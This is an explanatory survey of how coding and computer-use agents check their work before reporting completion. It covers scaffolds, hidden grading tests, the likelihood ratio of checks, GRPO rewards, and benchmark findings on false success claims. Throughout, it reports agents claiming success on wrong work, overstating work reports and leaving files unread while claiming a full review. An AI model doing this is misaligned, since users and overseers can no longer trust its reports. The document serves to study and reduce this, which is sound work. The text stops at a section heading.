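# Training coding and computer-use agents to verify their work before declaring completion

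## What an agent does between its last change and its report of success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs commands inside a software project. A computer-use agent works through the same interface a person uses, receiving screenshots and responding with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Both decide for themselves when a task is finished, and they often report wrong work as finished. A check is any action an agent takes to get outside evidence that its work is correct, such as running a test or opening the saved file. The natural time for a check is after the agent's last change and before it reports success.

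### How a run ends

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, runs its commands, returns the results and accepts its final submission. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early scaffold for coding. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command. It has commands for searching, viewing part of a file and editing a range of lines. The `submit` command packages all the edits as a patch (a file listing the changed lines) and ends the session.

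Other scaffolds use the same loop but end it differently. In mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, the model prints a fixed completion string followed by its patch. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope reproduces this protocol. OpenAI's Codex needs no special command, and its loop runs until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of its Copilot assistant, distinguishes the signal that the loop has stopped from `task_complete`, which means that the agent considers the task fulfilled. If the model stops in unattended mode without sending `task_complete`, the software prompts it to continue and not to signal completion while errors or steps remain, but does not ask for a test result.

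Computer-use agents also end a task by issuing a command. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) run agents in a virtual machine, where each action is a line of code, such as a click at given coordinates, and the agent issues `DONE` when it decides the task is finished. Developers can write stricter conditions into a prompt. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges candidate actions. These instructions allow `agent.done()` only when the task is already complete, but the command still works on an unfinished task.

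Some runs end without the agent claiming success. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when a run hit the cap. Such a run can leave broken code, but that alone is not a false success. In a false success, the agent reports that the task is done when the actual state shows it is not. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

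### One bug fix from start to finish

The command-line tools in Django, a Python web framework, print text through a class called `OutputWrapper`. Programs often hold printed text in a buffer and release it in batches. Calling `flush` should release it at once, so that a user sees "Working..." while the work is still going on. In one version of Django, calling `flush` on the wrapper did nothing. Gao (2026) gave this bug to coding agents in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*. A careful run might go as follows.

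The agent reads the bug report, searches the repository for `OutputWrapper` and finds that the class passes written text on to an underlying output object but never passes on a `flush`. Before changing anything, it reproduces the bug with a short script:

```
out = CountingOutput()        # stand-in that counts its flushes
wrapper = OutputWrapper(out)
wrapper.write("Working...")
before = out.flushes
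wrapper.flush()
assert out.flushes == before + 1
```

The script's last line fails on the original code because the count does not change. The agent then adds a `flush` method that calls the underlying object's `flush` if it has one. It reruns the script, which now passes, and runs the project's existing tests for command-line tools in case the edit broke something else. It reads through its changes, deletes the script and submits, telling the user in one sentence what it fixed.

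Prompts for coding agents generally include instructions for checking their work. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), for example, prompts the model to inspect the repository, reproduce the issue when possible, edit only the necessary source files, run visible checks, try edge cases and leave a clean set of changes. Reproducing the bug first takes a step or two, but it makes the reproduction script more useful for checking the fix later, because the agent has already seen the script fail on the buggy code.

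A check covers only the version of the work it ran on, so if an agent tidies its code after the tests pass, those results don't cover the final code. Gao therefore counts a completion as supported only if the latest passing results belong to the final source, identified by a fingerprint computed from its contents. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a window that starts earlier, when the environment first holds a complete, gradable solution. This window includes a whole cycle of checking, repairing and checking again. Gao's rule is narrower and suits the question of whether evidence supports a particular success report.

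In two of Gao's runs, a Qwen model produced a different patch. It made every `write` call flush the output but left the explicit `flush` as useless as before. The project's own test for this bug writes "Working...", flushes, writes "OK" and then asserts that the underlying object was flushed at some point. The writes had already flushed it, so the test passed, and the agent reported the bug as fixed. The patch also caused an error for output objects that can write but have no `flush`, which Django had previously accepted.

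### The tests that decide the grade

A coding agent's finished patch is usually checked for correctness by running a set of tests, called the grading tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a way to collect these tests in bulk from public projects. They looked for accepted code changes that resolved a reported issue and also altered the project's tests. The developers' code change is the reference fix, often called the gold patch. For each candidate task, they ran the developers' new tests before and after applying the reference fix, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

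A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, which shows whether the patch solves the reported problem. Regression tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it, so they catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests. To grade a patch, the evaluation service applies it and the developers' test changes to the original snapshot of the project, then runs both kinds of test (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

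The agent can neither see nor run this suite. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes it as hidden, and the *Socratic-SWE* prompt tells the model that it will not receive the benchmark's tests and should find the most relevant visible ones. Many regression tests are already in the repository, where the agent can find them, so in practice the fail-to-pass tests are the ones it lacks, and it has to produce its own evidence that the reported problem is gone.

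The agent also cannot see the reference fix, and it does not have to match it, because tests grade behaviour and a patch written quite differently can pass. Anthropic recommends having a reference solution because it proves that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. It does not prove that the graders catch every wrong answer. Django's own test for the flush bug fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix, as a fail-to-pass test should, but it also passes on the faulty Qwen patch.

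For computer-use agents, a script replaces the test suite. After the agent outputs `DONE`, OSWorld's software retrieves files, settings or browser data from the virtual machine and compares them with what the task required. For a web shop, Anthropic describes looking for the order in the site's records, because a confirmation page does not prove that the order went through.

### What a passing check is worth

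Whether a pass is good evidence depends on how often wrong work would have passed too. The likelihood ratio of a check puts this in a number:

ratio = P(pass given correct work) / P(pass given wrong work)

Medicine uses the same ratio to rate diagnostic tests. *Odds Law* (2026) derives from Bayes' theorem what it does to confidence. The odds of correctness are the probability that the work is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and a pass multiplies them:

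odds after the pass = ratio × odds before

Suppose half of an agent's patches are right, so the odds that a given patch is right start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that a test passes 95% of correct patches and 19% of wrong ones (invented figures). The ratio of those pass rates is 5, so a pass raises the odds to 5 to 1 and the probability that the patch is right from 50% to about 83%. If the test instead passes every correct patch and 98% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.02 and a pass raises the probability only to 50.5%. If the ratio is exactly 1, a pass doesn't change the odds. If wrong patches never pass, the ratio is infinite and a single pass shows that the patch is right.

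Checks range from substantive to perfunctory, with no sharp border between the two. A substantive check would probably have failed if the work had been wrong, so its ratio is well above 1. A perfunctory check would have passed either way, so its ratio is 1 or close to it.

The flush bug gives coding examples of both perfunctory and substantive checks. Suppose the agent edits the class, then runs a command that loads the edited file and sees no error message. This check is perfunctory because the file loads with the right patch, with the Qwen patch and with no patch. The counting script is substantive because it fails on the original code and on the Qwen patch but passes on a correct patch. Django's own test is harder to classify because it would expose a patch that never flushes anything, but not one that flushes at the wrong moment. The ratio therefore depends on both the test and the mistakes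 the agent is likely to make.

Deleting Amazon's cookies from Chrome is a desktop task whose result OSWorld's scripts can inspect. An agent might open the dialog for clearing browsing data, press the button, and take a screenshot showing that the dialog has closed. This check is perfunctory if the dialog closes regardless of the selected time range, since a setting of "last hour" would leave older cookies in place. Searching Chrome's list of stored site data for "amazon" is a substantive check, because any leftover cookie would show up there.

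Many of the checks agents run do not clearly pass or fail. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, distinguish assertions, which raise an error if a condition does not hold, from statements that only print a value. A script that only prints values can finish without an error whatever those values are. It provides some evidence when the agent compares a printed value with one it has independent reason to expect. Luo and colleagues use a separate category for checks that crash or time out before giving an answer, and Gao does the same for a test runner that breaks down before it reaches the test. An agent that treats such a result as a pass has no evidence that its change works.

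Luo and colleagues also define two rates that can be used to calculate the likelihood ratio of a pass. The correct pass rate is the share of correct solutions in which the agent's checks find no error, and the error detection rate is the share of wrong solutions in which they find one. If every check gives a usable result, the ratio is the correct pass rate divided by one minus the error detection rate.

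The arithmetic in *Odds Law* assumes that, given whether the work is right or wrong, the checker's errors are independent of those made in producing it. An agent can easily break this assumption by writing both the patch and the test, since it can carry one misunderstanding into both. If it takes the flush report to mean only that text should appear promptly, it may put the flush inside `write` and then write a test that checks that text appears promptly. Several independent checks each multiply the odds, but rerunning the same deterministic test on the same code doesn't change them further.

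A test that the agent wrote can also be wrong and reject good code. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives, under simplified assumptions, when passing a generated test still raises confidence in the code. A pass helps only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c), where p is the probability that the test's assertion is valid and c is the average share of the program's branches that the tests execute. If the tests cover half the branches, p must be above 2/3, and if they cover none, no value of p is high enough.

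### How training turns results into a signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making the choices in better-scoring attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup for coding agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. Each task has a repository, an issue description and a verifier, which is a program or model, separate from the agent, that judges whether the task was completed. In coding, the verifier runs the grading tests. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the finished work.

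A bare 1 or 0 leaves open whether an attempt was good for that particular task. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, answers this by comparing each rollout with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. When every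 rollout gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that task.

With an outcome reward, every token (word fragment) the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose one of the two passing rollouts ran the counting script on the flush bug and the other only loaded the edited file. Both get +1.73. A failing rollout that ran an excellent check, found its mistake and then ran out of steps gets −0.58 on every token, including those in the check. Outcome reward can favour substantive checks only indirectly, if they lead to more repairs and so to more passing rollouts.

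A process reward is given for intermediate steps, such as running a test after an edit. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that scores each step, normalises the scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so the text leading up to a good step also gets credit for it. The designer has to decide which steps to reward. A rule that rewards any command run after an edit would reward loading the file as much as running the counting script.

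## Measuring how often agents report wrong work as finished

Before training an agent to check its work, a developer needs to know how often it currently reports wrong work as finished. To measure this baseline, the developer runs the agent several times on each of a set of tasks with hidden grading tests. For every attempt, the developer records what the agent claimed at the end (success, failure or nothing), whether its work passed the hidden tests, and the result of the agent's last check. The agent must not see the hidden test results, because the developer is measuring whether it can tell for itself if its work is correct.

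The same records can give very different rates of false success, depending on the denominator. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 attempts right and claims success on all 80, plus 10 of the 20 it got wrong. False successes then make up 10% of attempts, 11% of success claims and 50% of failures. A user deciding whether to believe a report needs the 11%. Someone training the agent also needs the 50%, which is how often it claims success when its work is wrong.

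A cruder baseline compares how often an agent submits with how often the tests pass. Mehta (2026) made this comparison in *Confident and Wrong*, over 1,750 runs on 50 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and solved 44% of runs, while Gemini submitted in 70% of runs and solved 50%. An agent would often submit a plausible patch on all five runs of a task and fail every time through the same misreading, so agreement between runs was not reliable evidence that a patch was correct.

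### Twenty requests on the same code

When nobody notices an error, later work builds on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures this effect with BOBA-Bench, which contains 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a stretch of development in which the developers changed both code and tests. A language model wrote each specification from the new tests without seeing the developers' code, and models from three families had to accept it as sufficient. The developers' own changes pass every hidden test at every step.

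The agent receives one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. It can run commands and write tests, and it submits when it believes it has met the specification. A separate container then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and it gets the next request whether or not the tests pass. A submission counts as a miss if it adds a failure, either because the new behaviour is wrong or because it broke something that worked before.

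Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. On average, 51% of a model's attempts ended with a project that passed every hidden test, with a range from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In just under 40% of attempts, the model completed all 20 requests without a miss. The same models complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but small failure rates compound. If an agent fails 5% of requests independently, it has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of completing all 20.

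Across the first attempts, every test passed after 73% of the 55,545 graded requests, only older failures remained after 18%, and at least one new failure appeared after 8.6%. Agents seldom fixed older failures, as only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

Cuadron and Gupta also asked whether agents do worse when they build on their own code. When that code had passed its hidden tests, agents did only about 1 percentage point worse on it than on the developers' code. After an incorrect submission, however, five models failed the next request 22–30% of the time, compared with 4–17% after a correct one. Part of that gap arises because harder requests tend to follow incorrect submissions. When three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often, although the 9-point difference, for Claude Fable 5,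 could be chance.

### What a passing test run was worth

The agents used a test runner on 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing local run were still misses almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% against 8.6%), and 59% of misses came after a passing run.

The likelihood ratio of a passing run follows from the odds of correctness before and after it:

odds before = 91.4 / 8.6 ≈ 10.6

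odds after a pass = 91.7 / 8.3 ≈ 11.0

ratio = odds after / odds before ≈ 1.04

The 59% figure gives the same result. Misses are 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those after a passing run. If 59% of misses follow a passing run, then so do about 61% of all submissions (0.59 × 8.6 / 8.3). The share among correct submissions is about 61.3%, and dividing that by 59% gives 1.04 again. On average, these runs were perfunctory checks, since wrong work passed them almost as often as correct work did.

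The ratio describes how much a passing test run before submission raises confidence in the submitted code. It does not measure how many bugs the agents found and fixed earlier by testing, and the miss rate might have been much higher without any tests. It is also an average, so some individual tests may have been substantive.

In one miss, GPT-5.6 broke a feature of cleo, a command-line library, even though all 41 application tests passed. Request 8 had added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, and required two of them to register a command even when used alone. Request 9 required all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6, starting a fresh conversation, rewrote the two so that they registered nothing by themselves. It tested the combined form, saw the application tests pass and submitted. The rewrite caused two hidden tests from request 8 to fail.

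Sometimes the agent had already seen a relevant test fail. In at least 43 of a separate sample of 300 misses by five models, the test output included a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing the last time it appeared in the output. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend a feature over several stages, found a similarly weak link between agents' tests and the grade. Hidden fail-to-pass tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's final self-test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

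### A second reviewer or a word from outside

An obvious remedy is to have another model review the work. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed every implementation, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code, but they did not know which model had written it.

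Reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted roughly 92% of correct implementations and 77% of wrong ones, so its acceptance is only weak evidence that an implementation is correct (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2). The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. The test was hard because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's checks, and reviewing may also be difficult for reasons that go beyond this sample.

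Accurate external feedback helped much more. When a request left hidden tests failing, the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and were statistically significant for seven of the ten.

| Model | Chains completed, no message (%) | Wrong code accepted in review (%) | Correct code rejected in review (%) | Gain from "verification failed" (points) |
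|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 77.0 | 7.8 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 88.9 | 2.8 | +8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 40.4 | 58.4 | +2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | +12.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 94.4 | 1.2 | +22.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 90.5 | 1.2 | +16.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 41.6 | 57.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 54.9 | 41.5 | +1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 92.4 | 3.5 | +7.1 |
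| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 94.8 | 1.6 | +6.4 |

The first column averages eight attempts per chain, while the last compares single attempts with and without the message.

With the repairs, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent began each repair in a fresh conversation and had to work out again what it had built. In other runs, which kept one conversation throughout a chain, five models repaired 29–45% of their misses after a single message. Restarting the agent on the same broken code without the message did not help.

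In the continuous conversations, more specific feedback that named the failing tests raised the repair rate from about 30% to 46–47% for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised it to 54% and 59%, but most of the improvement came in the first four rounds. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most 2 points.

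The message came from the hidden tests, so it was more reliable than anything available to an agent in ordinary use. The experiment roughly shows how much a perfect yes-or-no check would help an agent whose ability to repair code stayed the same. More than half of the misses remained after one round of repair, so training agents only to check their work better would leave many of them unfixed.

### Why rates differ so much between settings

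In tau2-bench, simulated customers ask an agent to change a flight, return a purchase or fix a device, and a program compares the final state with what the task required. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 of these runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani classed a failure as a false success if the agent's closing message used a phrase such as "has been processed", and as an honest failure if it used one such as "I'm unable". Of the failures, 36% were false successes (about 6% of all runs), 44% were honest failures and the rest were unclear. These classifications agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

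False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also verify the state, which may discourage or expose a false claim of success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain worked this way and it produced only 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action had worked instead of looking at the result.

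On AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the share of false successes was 75.8%. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. But the way Advani selected the runs raises the figure. Advani kept only two scaffolds, because agents in the other two always wrote "success" on finishing, and left out 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. If all of those were failures in the two chosen scaffolds, the share would be about 29%. The runs also came from older models such as GPT-4o, so 75.8% is weak evidence about current ones.

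The share of counted failures that were false successes also varied by task. It was 94.5% on Spotify tasks and 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires an order or a payment. This share was also higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

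These differences make it risky to use someone else's rate as a baseline. A before-and-after comparison needs the same tasks, scaffold and rule for counting claims.

Measuring false success also requires the real final state. Advani had five language models judge transcripts and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones using AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. No judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate runs with confident closing language as successful, regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, which makes it useful for choosing runs to inspect, but when it flagged 10% of runs, half of those were false alarms.

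### Attempts that end without a claim

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that run out of time from agents that honestly report failure. Neither makes a false claim, so a careless count can mistake running out of time for honesty. The agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a microwave. To finish, an agent calls `done` and states whether it succeeded, and a hidden verifier checks the physical result. Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, 491 of 675 attempts failed.

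| Model and scaffold | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim | False claims, share of failures | False claims, share of failures with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 15% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference scaffold | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 27% | 48% |
| All nine combinations | 491 | 72 | 74 | 345 | 15% | 51% |

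Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 27% of its failed attempts in Claude Code and 34% in the reference scaffold, which makes it look more honest in Claude Code. The difference disappears among attempts that ended with a claim, because more of its failed attempts in Claude Code hit a limit before it could report anything. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false success claim in 75 attempts, but 70 of those attempts ended with no claim.

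Training could also reduce false claims of completion without making an agent any better at judging its work, because the agent could learn to keep checking until its budget ran out. Recording correct, false and missing claims separately would show whether this had happened.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents that keep building on their own code. The agent reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed steps. Such a report was therefore about 1.4 times as likely in a passed step as in a failed one, which makes it weak evidence of success. Another 19% of failed steps ended without a final report.

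### What system cards and report audits measure

Laboratories publish system cards describing how new models behaved in safety and capability tests, and some of the 2026 cards cover unverified claims of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 5 cards score "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has delegated work to) without verifying them. According to the firm Digital Applied (2026), the Claude Fable 5 card shows that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

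An agent that rarely writes dishonest summaries may still often produce wrong work, because it can truthfully report that all its tests passed when those tests missed a bug. Claude Fable 5 added a new failure on 8.4% of its BOBA-Bench requests. This figure and the rate of dishonest summaries come from different tasks and cannot be compared directly, but they show why a baseline should measure honesty and correctness separately.

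Smyth and colleagues measured honesty by comparing agents' reports with logs of the agents' activity. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the unopened files in another 27%, and admitted the omission in the rest. This method needs no hidden tests, but it cannot catch an agent that did everything it reported and still got the answer wrong.

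*AgentSWE* (2026) similarly counts a report as unsupported only if the record contradicts it; failing a held-out test is not enough. Some of the unsupported reports said that code worked when its final version had never run. Other reports claim more than a real test established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined, or 69%, overstated what the work achieved. In one database task, the agent announced that everything was complete after two index tests passed, but its code skipped the indexes on tables that already had a composite key.

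### Faults in the hidden tests

The measured miss rate depends on whether the hidden tests are correct. Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to identify the cause of each of the 4,787 new failures in the first attempts. Another model then reran 1,733 cases that the first had flagged as possible benchmark faults or left unexplained. It attributed 795 of them to the hidden tests, for example because a test required more than the specification stated. Those 795 cases are 17% of all the failures, and counting them as correct would lower the miss rate from 8.6% to about 7.2%. The labels are uncertain, since two model judges in an earlier round chose the same cause only 55% of the time.

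Faulty hidden tests could also make agents' checks look less useful than they are, because correct work that passes a good local test and then fails a faulty hidden one is counted as an error the local test missed. If all 795 faulty verdicts followed a passing local run, which is the assumption most favourable to the agents, the likelihood ratio of a passing run would rise from 1.04 to about 1.2, which is still weak evidence that the work is correct.

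Hidden tests can also pass faulty work when they don't cover the behaviour that is wrong. The faulty Qwen patch for the flush bug, for example, passed Django's own test. Some submissions that count as correct are therefore probably wrong. BOBA-Bench is also limited to Python, and half of its projects had no more than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. No human has yet reviewed its specifications. A team working in another language or on a much larger codebase would need to measure its own miss rate.

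## When checking is easier than doing the task

On BOBA-Bench, the message "verification failed" helped agents because it came from the hidden tests. An agent trained to check its own work has to detect failures itself. The training helps only if the agent is better at telling correct work from incorrect work than at producing correct work.

### Choosing among several attempts

Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it by comparing two accuracies. The first is the probability that a single attempt at a task is correct. For the second, a model makes n attempts at the same task and a verifier picks one of them. The gap is positive when

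P(picked attempt is correct) > P(single attempt is correct)

If an agent is right 60% of the time, a perfect verifier choosing between two independent attempts would raise its success rate to 84%, because it succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct. A verifier that picks at random would leave the rate at 60%.

Real checks fall somewhere between. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and a check accepts a share T of correct work and a share F of wrong work. The agent makes two independent attempts and submits the one the check accepts, or picks at random if it accepts both or neither. Working through the cases gives

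accuracy after picking = p + p(1 − p)(T − F)

The gap is therefore positive exactly when the check accepts correct work at a higher rate than wrong work. A check can help even if it is wrong more often than the agent. For example, if an agent is right 95% of the time and its check accepts 80% of correct work and rejects 80% of wrong work, then 98.7% of the accepted work is right. However, the check also rejects 19 correct results for every 4 wrong ones.

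*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined the gap as the gain in average quality when outputs are weighted according to a verifier's scores. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the accuracy of all outputs.

### What a check does to the accepted work

If an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right and a check accepts 90% of correct work, the check accepts 54 of the 60 correct results. If it rejects only 10% of the 40 wrong results, it also accepts 36 of those, so 60% of the accepted results are correct (54 of 90), the same as without the check. If it rejects half of the wrong results, it accepts only 20 of them, and 73% of the accepted results are correct (54 of 74).

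| Wrong work rejected | Results accepted, of 100 | Accepted work that is right | All work right after one fresh attempt at rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 74 | 73% | 70% |
| 90% | 58 | 93% | 79% |

The last column assumes that the agent starts again on each rejected task and submits the second attempt regardless. This gives the same gain as picking between two attempts. The column also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, which is optimistic, since Mehta found agents that failed all five runs of a task because they misread it the same way each time.

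*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured these rates on real patches. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later recheck of every label. The reviewers could run code and write tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they accepted 45–78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones. With correct and wrong patches weighted equally, their verdicts were right 58–74% of the time, compared with 53% for reviewers on BOBA-Bench.

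If half of all incoming patches were wrong, 58% of those that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted at low effort would be correct, compared with 67% at medium effort and 68% at high. These figures may be too low because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Accepting some of those patches could therefore have been reasonable.

### Reading code, writing a test and interpreting the result

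An agent can check code by reading it, or by writing a test, running it and interpreting the result. It may be good at some of these and poor at others.

Models that judge code by reading it reject some correct code and accept some incorrect code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often judged correct code to be failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared the verdicts of a fixed set of judge models with test results. The judges accepted a larger share of the patches that failed the tests when a more capable agent had written them. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations on 250 issues, the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. This is only an association, but a likely explanation is that a capable agent's wrong patch looks more like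 a right one.

How hard it is to write a useful test depends on what the agent knows about the failure. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes reproducing a known failure from discovering an unknown one because they start from different information. The counting script for Django's flush bug was fairly easy to write because the bug report said that `flush` did nothing. Without it, the agent would first have had to suspect `flush`.

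A good test helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In some of the BOBA-Bench misses, the agent submitted its work even though a test had exposed the error, so writing better tests would not have helped.

### Training on answers or on verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to solve mathematics problems also makes it better at judging its own answers. If it did, there would be little reason to train checking separately. For each of three small Qwen models, one copy received a reward for correct answers and another only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. Both copies trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

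The labels for the judging task came from reference answers. Each training batch contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. The procedure also dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

| Model | Verdicts right before training (%) | After answer training (%) | After verdict training (%) | Problems solved after answer training (%) | Problems solved after verdict training (%) |
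|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The verdict columns cover solutions by a different model, and the last two columns average six mathematics benchmarks.

Answer training left the smallest model's judgement almost unchanged and made the 3B model's worse. But it improved the 7B model's verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as verdict training did. The finding that better generation does not bring better verification therefore comes mainly from the two smaller models.

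Training on verdicts had a more consistent effect on problem solving. Models trained only on verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained on answers, and they wrote much less. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after verdict training, compared with 4,458 after answer training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting its errors earlier. To support this explanation, they gave models partial solutions with mistakes inserted, and the verdict-trained model recovered more often.

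They also ran a test close to the formal definition of the gap. The smallest model attempted each problem several times, and its verdicts on those attempts counted alongside a majority vote. On the MATH500 benchmark, adding the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% for the model trained on verdicts but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% for the one trained on answers.

Alternating the two kinds of training did best overall, raising the 7B model's average from 38.9% to 40.3%. Mixing both objectives into each step lowered it to 37.2%. None of this involved running code, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the results are a reason to try verdict training on coding agents but don't show that it works for them.

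The outside labels probably mattered. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model without them by rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. On one dataset it peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then collapsed, as the model learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds when models trained on outputs they had approved themselves.

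### Defects that the task does not mention

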